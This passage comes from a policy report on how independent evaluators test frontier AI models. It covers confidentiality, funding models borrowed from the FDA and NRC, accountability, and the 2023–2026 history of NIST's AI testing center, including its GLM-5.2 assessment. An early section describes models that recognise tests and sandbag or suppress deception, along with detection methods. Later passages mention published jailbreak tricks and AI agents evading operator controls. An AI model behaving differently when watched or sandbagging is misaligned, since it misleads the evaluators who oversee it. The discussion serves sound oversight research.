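A result can also go out of date even if the test is still good. Developers change filters, tools and instructions without changing the underlying model, and Brundage and colleagues warn that even modest changes can make a system easier or harder to misuse. They recommend automatic monitoring after release, with certificates that lapse when something important changes. An evaluator that tests each model only once can't provide this.

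### Models that recognize a test

A test is a good guide to real use only if the model behaves the same way in both. A model with *evaluation awareness* detects that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. It could avoid deceptive behavior that it would show elsewhere, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task, which researchers call *sandbagging*. In either case, the evaluator would conclude that the model is safer than it is.

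Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It couldn't be sure how much of the model's low rates of deception came from good behavior and how much from awareness of the test. Charnock and colleagues suggest that a developer's full internal reports and transcripts could help separate the two.

More realistic tests should help, but they take work to build. To test whether attackers can hijack an AI agent, the NIST center built a replica of Google's office software and filled it with thousands of realistic files. Deeper access gives evaluators other ways to check. Reasoning traces sometimes include a remark that the model is probably being tested, although the absence of such a remark proves little. Fine-tuning may recover an ability that the model withheld. Brundage and colleagues include sandbagging investigations from their moderate level upward,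 where evaluators can examine the model's internals.

This problem weakens one argument for relying on queries. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* holds that query results reflect how a system would behave in practice. That assumption is reasonable for a loan-scoring program, which cannot tell an auditor from an applicant, but much less safe for a model that can.

### Clearances and trade secrets

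An evaluator judging whether a model would help someone build a weapon has to know which steps are difficult, and some of that knowledge is classified. The NIST center gets help from a taskforce it chairs, whose members include the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of Energy, Homeland Security and War. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also support testing in classified environments, which the national laboratories already have, as Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

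Clearances make hiring even harder. The background checks can take months, and the government generally grants clearances only to US citizens, while many AI researchers are foreign nationals. Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may also keep foreign nationals from seeing some unclassified information. A small cleared team could handle weapons tests while others test everything else, but the uncleared staff would then have to take some of their colleagues' conclusions on trust.

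Developers also have secrets to protect. According to Brundage and colleagues, at least two frontier companies have had AI research stolen. An evaluator that works for several competitors could also unintentionally carry ideas between them. Other industries handle such risks with monitored laptops, supervised reading rooms, accounts that expire and nondisclosure agreements. Charnock and colleagues think these measures can probably manage the risk, though the measures take up the developer's staff time.

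Evaluators need to keep their tests secret as well. If a developer obtains the questions, it can train a model on them, deliberately or by accident, and a high score then means little. When METR runs its private tasks on open-source models, it uses only providers that retain no data.

### Secrecy and replication

Scientists normally check each other's results by repeating the work, which they can't do if the evidence is confidential. Under its agreement with METR, for example, Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's report, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its own findings depended on the missing material. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR reported that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR published a table showing which important evidence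 it could and could not discuss.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a response in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the danger that worried METR. This is a serious argument, but it also suits the company, and outsiders can't tell how many of the redactions it justifies. METR's researchers disagreed about parts of the evidence, so a second opinion would have been valuable.

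An evaluator's findings can be checked without being published. Brundage and colleagues propose that, at high levels of assurance, an oversight body should receive the unredacted report and be able to inspect the audit itself. Another evaluator could also repeat the tests under the same confidentiality rules if the developer keeps the same version of the model available. A government host could arrange either check more easily than a private evaluator, whose contract may forbid it to share its evidence with anyone.

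Software might allow some checking without sharing the secrets. On March 27, 2026, the NIST center signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops tools for computing on data its owner won't share. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), the two will study how to evaluate AI systems when the data, the model or the test itself must stay confidential. The project uses OpenMined's PySyft software. With PySyft, a researcher typically sends code to where the data is stored, the owner approves it, and only the agreed results come back.

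A *secure enclave* is a sealed part of a computer chip whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. A developer could load its model into one and an evaluator its questions, without either seeing the other's. As of January 2026, OpenMined had tried this with Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that enclaves still require all parties to be online at the same time, and that such privacy tools need to handle large computations more efficiently.

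NIST announced the agreement as research and gave no date for using the methods on a frontier model. It said the work might measure, for example, AI's effects on workers and productivity, which are easier to study than weapons or cyberattacks. Even when mature, the methods would cover only what a computer can run. A second team could use them to repeat a benchmark on a hidden model, but not to check what Anthropic's researchers told METR in interviews.

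## Who pays an evaluator and who checks it

Testing a frontier developer in moderate depth costs at least $1 million, and whoever funds the work can usually stop funding it. The five main funding sources differ in who can withdraw the money and in what an evaluator might do to keep it.

| Source | Who can cut it off | What the evaluator has reason to do |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriations | Congress, every year; the administration, by blocking hiring | Avoid embarrassing the politicians in charge |
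| User fees | Congress, when the fee law expires | Work fast, and favor the tasks that payers want |
| Compulsory levy paid into a common pool | Whoever sets the levy | Exaggerate dangers to justify a larger levy, or soften findings if payers lobby well |
| Direct payment by the audited company | The company, when the contract ends | Write a report that the client will accept |
| Philanthropy | The donor, when the grant ends | Study the dangers that interest the donor |

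The NIST center depends on annual appropriations, apart from a $10 million federal loan split over two years. In June, a House procedural rule kept members from proposing more than $20 million for it, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

Auditors have an incentive to be lenient when the companies they audit pay them directly. The Gujarat trial reduced this incentive, partly by paying auditors from a central pool. The Federation of American Scientists proposes an opt-in industry fee for its clearinghouse. This is better than direct payment because the developer doesn't pay its own auditor, but a developer that dislikes the results could still opt out.

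Philanthropic funding, which METR relies on, frees an evaluator from depending on developers or politicians for money. But a donor worried about engineered pandemics will probably not pay for tests of discrimination in hiring software. A single foundation can also fund evaluators, the researchers who assess them and the press that covers them. The publication Transformer, for example, discloses that its primary funder is the philanthropic organization Coefficient Giving.

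### How drug companies pay for drug review

Drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) since the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992. FDA official Andrew Kish recalled that before the act, the agency had backlogs of overdue applications and too few staff to review them. Fees covered 7% of the drug-review program in 1993 and 78% in 2024, according to RAPS's *Makary suggests lower PDUFA fees*.

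In fiscal 2027, a company pays the FDA $4,600,753 to submit a drug application that requires clinical data, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. It also pays $416,857 a year for each eligible approved drug. The FDA uses a formula in the law to calculate the total it should collect, then divides that total among the expected payers. The FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan* gives a target of $1.556 billion for fiscal 2026, with 80% from the yearly fees and 20% from application fees.

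The FDA's fee system removes the most obvious temptation, which is to approve drugs for the money. A company owes the application fee when it applies, whatever the FDA later decides, and the money goes into a pool. Approval does add a product on which the company owes yearly fees, but it doesn't directly enlarge the FDA's budget, because the total is fixed and the fee per product falls as the number of products rises.

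Congress still controls the FDA's money because its annual appropriation sets both how much the agency may collect in fees and how much it gets from taxpayers, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* explains. Before 2010 the FDA collected about $79 million more in fees than appropriations laws specified, and it still can't spend that money.

The FDA may spend the fees only if it also spends a minimum amount of taxpayers' money on drug review, about $295 million in fiscal 2026. The American Action Forum's *Primer* describes this kind of rule as a guard against fees replacing public funding. But the FDA warns that when its appropriation doesn't keep up with costs, it may cut other work to meet the minimum. An AI evaluator with a similar rule might protect the tests that developers pay for by cutting its research on foreign models, whose makers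 pay nothing.

The FDA can keep up to 14 weeks' worth of fees in reserve, which helps it continue working when Congress fails to pass a budget. But the reserve doesn't protect it from cuts by the administration, which eliminated 3,500 FDA positions in 2025, nearly a fifth of the workforce, according to ITIF's *Preserving PDUFA Is Critical for US Biopharmaceutical Innovation* (2025). That fiscal year the FDA hired only 24 of the 82 people it had planned to add under its current fee agreement, although it had unspent fees.

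### What the companies get for their money

No single drug company can cut off the fees, but the industry as a group has great influence over them. The FDA's authority to collect them expires every five years, next on September 30, 2027. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with the industry over the fees and its own performance goals, such as how quickly it will review applications.

The latest agreement took 127 negotiating sessions, according to Orelli (2026) in *BIO 2026*. The FDA consulted consumer groups separately, and its summary of their April meeting (FDA, 2026) records concerns about public health, transparency and independent researchers' access to data. The industry appears to have turned a proposed $10 million penalty for running first human trials abroad into a $2 million discount for running them in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from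 punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The draft the FDA released in August kept a discount, now half the application fee, and cut the program's base revenue by about $48 million, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026).

It's fairly clear that the fees made reviews faster. The trade group BIO (2026) credits them with largely ending the "drug lag", the delay in new medicines reaching American patients. BIO represents companies that benefit from faster reviews, but independent research also finds that approval times fell. The cause is harder to isolate because the FDA got more money, more staff and review deadlines at the same time.

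The evidence on safety is mixed. In 2008, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster access to drugs under the early fee laws saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe cost no more than about 56,000. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, published the same year by Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, found that the FDA approved many drugs just before its deadlines, and that these drugs later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. Carpenter and his colleagues made corrections and defended their main conclusion.

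These findings are compatible, since faster review can save lives overall while rushed decisions cause avoidable harm. Paying the fees also doesn't guarantee approval. The FDA approved 76% of priority applications and 68% of standard ones from fiscal 2024 in the first round of review, according to its preliminary figures, though these can't show whether its standards have changed.

For AI, the finding about deadlines matters more than the one about fees. Trump's June order and Gottheimer's bill both put time limits on testing, so evaluators could feel pressure to finish a difficult test too early even if taxpayers covered the whole cost.

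### How nuclear companies pay for nuclear oversight

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects reactors, must recover nearly all of its budget from the companies it oversees, apart from activities that Congress or the commission has excluded. The NRC's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) lists a budget of $971.5 million, of which fees must cover $818.8 million. About $188 million comes from charges for specific services, such as reviewing an application, and about $631 million from annual fees. The annual fee for each of the country's 95 operating power reactors is $5.554 million.

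The NRC bills most reviews by the hour. It divides the relevant part of its budget by the hours its staff are expected to spend directly on regulatory work:

$788.9 million ÷ 2,343,090 hours ≈ $337 an hour.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) hourly rate was $318 the year before. It rose mainly because the NRC expected to have about 121 fewer staff doing this work, so each remaining hour had to cover more overhead. A small AI evaluator with expensive computers and secure offices would have the same problem if it billed by the hour. Developers would also have a financial reason to object when an evaluator wanted more time to investigate a strange result.

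Politicians have used the fees to influence the NRC. In 2024 Congress created a reduced rate, now $154 an hour, for companies applying to build advanced reactors. In 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to set deadlines for its decisions and to enforce them with fixed caps on its fees. The caps took effect in August 2026 and cover work that requires a final safety evaluation. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports fee reform, asked the NRC not to adopt the caps because it doubted they would make reviews more efficient. A cap limits what applicants pay, but a difficult safety question can then cost the NRC money.

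Annual fees avoid this problem because they don't depend on how long a review takes. They work well when there are many payers. If one reactor closed and the NRC's costs stayed the same, each of the other 94 would pay about $59,000 more. If two developers shared the cost of an AI evaluator and one left, the other's bill could double.

### Splitting a $100 million levy

New York has passed a levy on AI developers. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must pay for the state office that administers the law. They can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without paying. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amended law, which takes effect on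 January 1, 2027. The office is part of the New York Department of Financial Services, which already gets all its money from the companies it regulates. The office will oversee developers' disclosures but has no duty to test models.

The law divides the cost into "pro rata shares" without saying what determines them. If Congress imposed a $100 million yearly levy on OpenAI and Anthropic to pay for testing, the levy would equal about 0.11% of their combined annualized revenue of $87 billion, based on reports of over $40 billion for OpenAI in August 2026 and over $47 billion for Anthropic in May. The percentage would probably be lower by the end of the year, since both companies were growing quickly.

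| Basis for the split | OpenAI pays | Anthropic pays |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of $40 billion and $47 billion | $46.0 million | $54.0 million |
| Training compute, if OpenAI used twice as much | $66.7 million | $33.3 million |
| Models tested, if OpenAI had four and Anthropic six | $40.0 million | $60.0 million |

The compute and model figures are invented for illustration. The choice of formula could change either company's bill by tens of millions of dollars, so both would have good reason to lobby over it.

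A levy based on revenue would be the easiest to check, and a developer couldn't reduce its share by avoiding tests. But it would need a rule for Google, whose parent company earns most of its money from advertising. Training compute may be a better guide to how powerful a company's models are, but a levy based on it would give developers a reason to underreport their training runs to the body that needs accurate records of them.

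Charging per model follows the cost of testing most closely, but it discourages testing. If OpenAI submitted two models instead of four, its bill would fall from $40 million to $25 million and Anthropic's would rise to $75 million. OpenAI could do this by releasing several large changes under one model name.

A mixture of fees like the FDA's would reduce this incentive. If Congress raised 80% of the levy by revenue and 20% by models tested, OpenAI would pay about $44.8 million and Anthropic $55.2 million. Under this formula, submitting two fewer models would save OpenAI only $3 million. Congress would still have to decide whether the evaluator could spend the money without a new appropriation each year. If it could not, the evaluator would still depend on the annual budget process, though not on developers' payments.

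### Who can demand an explanation

An accountable evaluator must explain what it has done and be subject to correction by someone else. One that publishes a detailed report but ignores every error readers find meets only the first requirement. American law provides several ways to demand explanations and make corrections, but many were written for government agencies.

| Instrument | Federal agency | Contractor running a public laboratory | University | Private firm |
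|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional oversight | Hearings, subpoenas and the budget | Subpoenas, and pressure through the sponsoring agency | Subpoenas, and conditions on federal grants | Subpoenas |
| Inspectors general | All programs | Federally funded work | Federal grants and contracts | Federal contracts; otherwise mainly the agency that licenses the firm |
| Government Accountability Office (GAO) | Spending and performance | Federally funded work | Use of federal money | Use of federal money |
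| Freedom of information law | Agency records, with exemptions | Mainly records the agency holds or controls | State law for public universities; some federally funded research data | Mainly records it gives an agency |
| Judicial review | Decisions with legal effect | Usually contract or injury suits instead | Some decisions of public universities | Usually contract or injury suits instead |
| Publication duties | By statute | By contract | By grant or contract | By license or contract |
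| Liability | Narrow, because of government immunity | Possible, though the government may cover the cost | Possible, with immunity for many state universities | Possible, though contracts often limit it |

An inspector general works inside a federal agency and investigates waste, fraud and misconduct. At the NRC, the companies' hourly fees also help pay for the inspector general. The position doesn't guarantee independence. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general at once.

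The GAO, which audits agencies for Congress, reported to two congressional committees on the NRC's new fee rule in July 2026 (GAO, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2026). Such auditors can readily examine whether an evaluator spent its money properly, but they would need AI specialists and access to confidential evidence to judge whether it tested a model well.

Freedom of information law is a weaker check than it might appear from the table. Federal law exempts classified information and trade secrets, which together cover much of what an evaluator learns. New York's law goes further and exempts all reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests. The state's AI office must publish an annual report starting in 2028, but the incident data in it will be anonymized and combined.

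A developer could go to court to challenge a federal decision to block its model. It would probably have more trouble challenging a critical report, because courts generally review only agency actions that have legal consequences. Giving an evaluator more power would therefore expose it to more judicial review.

Liability is the main check that affects private firms more than public bodies. A developer could sue a careless auditor for breach of contract, but members of the public harmed by the model would usually find it harder to sue because they didn't hire the auditor. The threat of a lawsuit could also make an evaluator too cautious, especially if a wealthy developer disputes a finding that the evaluator can't fully explain without revealing secrets.

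Contracts can fill some of these gaps. As a condition of public money or a license, the government can require a university or private firm to open its records to the GAO, publish its methods and let another team repeat its tests. These duties have to be in the agreement from the start, since the government has much less leverage later.

### Does independence make an evaluator less accountable?

Shielding an agency from dismissals and budget cuts makes it more independent but less accountable. A president who can dismiss the head of an evaluator can replace an incompetent one, but can also punish a good one for an unwelcome finding. Protecting the head from dismissal makes both harder.

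Most ways of holding an evaluator accountable don't reduce its independence. An outside expert can audit the evaluator's accounts or repeat its tests without controlling its conclusions. The Gujarat trial made auditors both more independent of the plants they audited and more accountable for their readings. A private auditor working under a confidential contract may be neither independent nor accountable, since its client can replace it and nobody else can read its report.

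Who the evaluator answers to also matters. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns as head of the NIST center four days after he started, and in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its model assessments, as Transformer reported. The center plainly answered to the president, but without those assessments the public and most researchers had much less information to judge its work by.

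Congress could protect the head of an evaluation body from dismissal, if the courts still allow it, while requiring published methods, GAO audits and repeat tests by a second team. That protection would also make it harder to remove a head who is merely bad at the job. A fixed term would limit the harm, though AI can change a lot even in a term of a few years.

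## The AI testing center at NIST, 2023 to 2026

No law establishes the NIST center, so its head has no fixed term set by law. The Biden administration announced it as the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023, at a summit on AI safety in Britain. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024, and it had an initial budget of $10 million that March, according to the EA Crux Project's reference page *US AI Safety Institute*. Its yearly appropriation was still $10 million in 2026.

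### New duties in June 2025

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. MeriTalk quotes him complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security" and promising that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But testing remained a major part of the duties his department published with the new name. The center would make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It would also compare American and foreign systems, look for back doors in foreign systems and help write voluntary standards.

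Two other duties fit badly with testing. The center became industry's main point of contact in the government and was to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. An office that argues against regulating American models has some reason to play down evidence that one of them is dangerous. In slides from March 2026, NIST listed five focus areas for the center, in this order: the adoption of AI in the American economy, the adoption of American AI abroad, competition with China, the secure deployment of American AI, and the protection of American AI from adversaries.

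### What "independent" means for a unit of the Commerce Department

The center is part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary the president can dismiss at will. In its November story about the center, the Associated Press called it "an independent division of the Commerce Department", which is accurate only in the sense that no developer controls it.

Transformer reported in July that no statute set out the center's responsibilities. The center relies on general powers that Congress gave NIST and other federal laboratories. The National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 directs NIST to support measurement research and voluntary standards for AI, and the Federal Technology Transfer Act of 1986 lets federal laboratories sign joint research agreements with companies. Neither law requires the center to exist, so Lutnick could change its name and priorities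 with an announcement, and his successor could do the same.

### Agreements, partners and money

The center gets unreleased models through voluntary agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have worked with it since the Biden administration, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. The agreements cover research and testing before and after release. NIST said it had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, so political priorities can affect the terms of testing. No government official or company is legally required to act on the center's findings.

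The interagency Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) taskforce lends the center expertise. The center depends on the taskforce's member agencies most for classified work because, under its list of duties, it leads only unclassified evaluations.

The center had conducted more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, or roughly one every three weeks since its first budget. That is fast for such a small office, though the total doesn't show how thorough the tests were. Only a handful of the results are public. Between its renaming in June 2025 and June 2026, the center published evaluations of models from two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. NIST's list of the center's news includes no evaluation from that period devoted to an American model.

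Press reports give two figures for the center's 2026 budget, and both are right. AP uses the center's regular income, the $10 million that Congress appropriated. Transformer uses about $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million loan that the center is spreading over two years. The loan comes from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances technology projects at federal agencies. This difference is why AP puts the budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's and Transformer puts it at slightly more than one-sixth.

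Some of the center's work has little to do with frontier risks. In March 2026 it agreed to help the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's purchasing agency, test models for USAi, a platform where federal agencies try out AI tools. The center would supply tools and guidance for choosing benchmarks and testing models on real government tasks. Around the same time, GSA published a draft contract clause that would allow the government to test AI products for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content". According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, it was unclear whether the joint evaluations would look for such content, and GSA did not answer questions about its criteria or publishing the results.

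A partnership with Scale AI, a company that builds tests for governments and businesses, has taken longer to produce results. The two announced a research agreement in February 2025, and Scale published their first benchmark, DualChem, on October 28, 2026. It contains 600 chemistry questions that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that Scale tested roughly 30 frontier models on it. They were generally about 50% accurate, and the best scored around 67%. The models usually answered even when they recognized that a question could be dangerous. The government chose the subject, and Scale kept the questions private so that developers could not train on them. Twenty months is a long wait for a benchmark in this field, although later ones may take less time.

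NIST also tests AI outside the center. In July 2026 it launched the AI Technology Evaluation, which grades models on data that developers have not seen (Kelley 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The testbed belongs to NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division, so it would presumably stay at NIST if Congress moved the center elsewhere.

### A published evaluation: GLM-5.2

The report on GLM-5.2 gives a good idea of the center's technical ability. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the model on June 16, 2026, with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The center finished its assessment on July 8 and published it on July 17.

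According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), evaluators downloaded the model and ran it on cloud servers they controlled instead of using Z.ai's service. They checked their setup by reproducing two of Z.ai's published results. They compared GLM-5.2 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, and with three American models: Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. For the capability tests, they used versions of the American models without the outer safeguards that block dangerous requests. These versions still had the refusals that developers had trained into them, so the scores could understate what the models can do.

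In ExploitBench, a model receives a vulnerable version of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark covers 41 flaws, and a model can earn credit for 16 steps, from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code. CTF-Archive consists of hacking puzzles. In PortBench, which the center wrote and keeps private, a model must rewrite a program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the new version. SWE-Bench Verified uses real bugs from public software projects, and GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions.

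| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | not available | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive | 39.3 | 32 (estimated) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

The center combined these and other results using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and test-taker ability together. It concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it was released. Overall, the model was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, it was similar to Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

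The results on PortBench, a private test, are the best argument for having an outside evaluator. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but the center found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. GLM-5.2 trailed Opus 4.8 by 19 percentage points on PortBench but by only 12 on the public SWE-Bench Verified. Training on public test questions could explain the difference, though PortBench may measure a different skill.

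The center also tested the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when evaluators used published tricks for getting around refusals. But it refused none of 10 tasks that required building a working attack but had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct, so it can't show how much the model would help someone make a weapon. The center noted that anyone running an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

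This is careful work for a small office, and it took about three weeks from the model's release. But it was politically easy, because the center needed no permission to test a model it could download, and the finding that American models were ahead suited the administration. The report is therefore good evidence of the center's technical capacity but little evidence of its independence. The events of 2026 are more useful for judging that.

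### April to August 2026

The White House forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April after he had led the center for four days. Officials abruptly asked him to resign, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Some officials believed the administration's feud with Anthropic was the reason. Transformer also links his removal partly to hostility toward the company. No named official confirms this motive in either account, but the removal is not in dispute. Chris Fall replaced him.

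On May 5 the center announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The Commerce Department took the announcement off its website later that month without explanation, Transformer reported. Unnamed sources told the Journal that White House officials had ordered the removal while finishing an executive order on frontier models. The removal showed that the center could not decide for itself what to tell the public about its own contracts. It did not necessarily cancel the agreements, and the text of the announcement is still available on a press-release service.

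On June 2, President Trump signed the order, which set up the voluntary process for early government access. The Journal's sources said some administration officials thought the order assigned a new group work that the center was already doing. The Journal called the order a win for National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in evaluating models. A White House national-security memo published around the same time names security officials in its section on AI threats, but not the center.

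Cairncross and other officials then told the center to stop publishing its model assessments while the government put the order into effect, according to the same unnamed sources. White House spokeswoman Liz Huston replied in much vaguer terms, saying that "numerous agencies" were carrying out the president's AI agenda and that the whole administration was working closely together. She also praised Cairncross. The center continued testing models internally.

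The halt was not complete, so AP's statement that the center "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. The GLM-5.2 assessment appeared in July and included scores for three American models for comparison. The same month, the British institute and the center published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), on a Moonshot AI model whose weights were not yet public. The best American models built attacks that could run an attacker's code in 20 of 41 tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 built none, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Officials may have exempted Chinese models from the halt or approved these two reports individually. The center had published no separate report on an American model in the year before the halt, so the public had already lost much of the center's information on American models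 by June.

OpenAI talked with administration officials about preserving the center's power, the Journal's sources said, and publicly called for the center to have more resources and responsibilities. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, praised its sophisticated testing and its relationships with leading companies. OpenAI's support is weak evidence that the center was a demanding evaluator, because the likely alternative was more control by security officials, whom companies might expect to delay releases. Lehane's praise could still be a fair assessment of good technical work.

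The center had little influence over the government's most important decisions about particular models. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The center appears to have tested the blocked model days before it went offline, and Fall was briefed on its technical capabilities. But Transformer reports that the decision came out of a struggle among people close to the president, including Bessent, Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Politico's account, which Transformer cites, names seven officials who took part in the early discussions, and none worked at the center. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the department to work with the company on restoring access.

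With GPT-5.6, too, the center ran the extra tests, but higher-ranking officials decided when OpenAI could release the model. Transformer calls the center's role in both cases peripheral.

These cases complicate the argument for keeping an evaluator in a department with regulatory power. The Commerce Department administers export controls, so the center was already in the same department as officials who could restrict a model, but this did not give its findings much weight. Part of the reason may be that the White House took over the decision, which it could also do if the evaluator were in another department.

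In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports on the safety of AI systems had stopped. Fall resigned after a few months in the job. By November, the head of NIST was also the center's acting director.

### New names and new overseers in the autumn

The second renaming resulted mainly from a change in terminology across federal agencies. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and ordered agencies to use it in official communications and documents not required by statute, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. By September 30, NIST had retitled a general topic page dating from 2017 *Super intelligence*. The center became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In late November, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* listed essentially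 the same duties as Lutnick's June 2025 announcement, with "SI" in place of "AI".

On October 4, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. He said it would keep America ahead in AI and coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar*, an NPR report, lists the other members he named as the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the director of the Office of Personnel Management, and the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. None of them comes from the Commerce Department. The White House later told AP that Trump had formally established the force but did not answer specific questions about the center.

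Eight days after Trump's announcement, the news website The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The report cited an unnamed White House official, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. An unnamed Commerce official told The Information that about six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Cairncross and Kratsios to manage the center jointly with him. If this is right, the invitation came around the time of Burns's removal, and the Commerce Department itself helped bring the White House in.

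In AP's slightly different November account, two former government officials, also unnamed, said the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement might have been a first step toward the planned move, or a substitute for it. Neither the White House nor the Commerce Department had publicly confirmed either account when the stories appeared. It is reasonable to believe that the White House was becoming more involved, since two news organizations reported it separately, but it is unclear whether anyone formally changed jobs.

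The center continued to publish guidance. On October 16 it released *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), written with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. The document lists ten practices for handling incidents in which AI agents evade their operators' controls during training or testing. The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The practices address a real problem after the Hugging Face attack, but they are voluntary and a poor substitute for reports on particular models.

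### Politicization or influence

Critics of the center's link to the White House fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the AI industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told AP that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan technical experts would make policy in this area. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, has a broader objection that would apply even if officials left every finding intact. He argues that the administration is treating model safety as a national-security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion, which draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

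Others think that working more closely with the president's staff could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The White House official who spoke to The Information said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. The summer's events give this argument some support, since the center tested the models but the decisions about what to do with them were mostly made elsewhere.

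The record so far supports the critics on independence. The White House removed a director and, if the Journal's sources are right, withdrew an announcement and stopped reports before it had any known formal role in running the center. A closer link would make such intervention easier. It might also help evaluators report unwelcome results to senior officials quickly, but only if those officials want to hear them and the evaluators don't fear losing their jobs.

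Both predictions could come true: the center could gain money and influence inside the government while the public learns even less about American models. The first signs are discouraging for people outside the government, since NIST's news list in November showed no model assessment later than July's report on Kimi K3.

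## Expanding the NIST center, and what Britain's larger institute shows

Expanding the NIST center can mean giving it more money, establishing it by statute, requiring developers to give it access, or moving it out of NIST. Each reform addresses a different weakness, and Congress could pass any one of them alone.

| Reform | What it would repair | What it would leave as it is |
|---|---|---|
| More money | The shortage of testers and computing power | Developers' freedom to refuse access; officials' control over publication |
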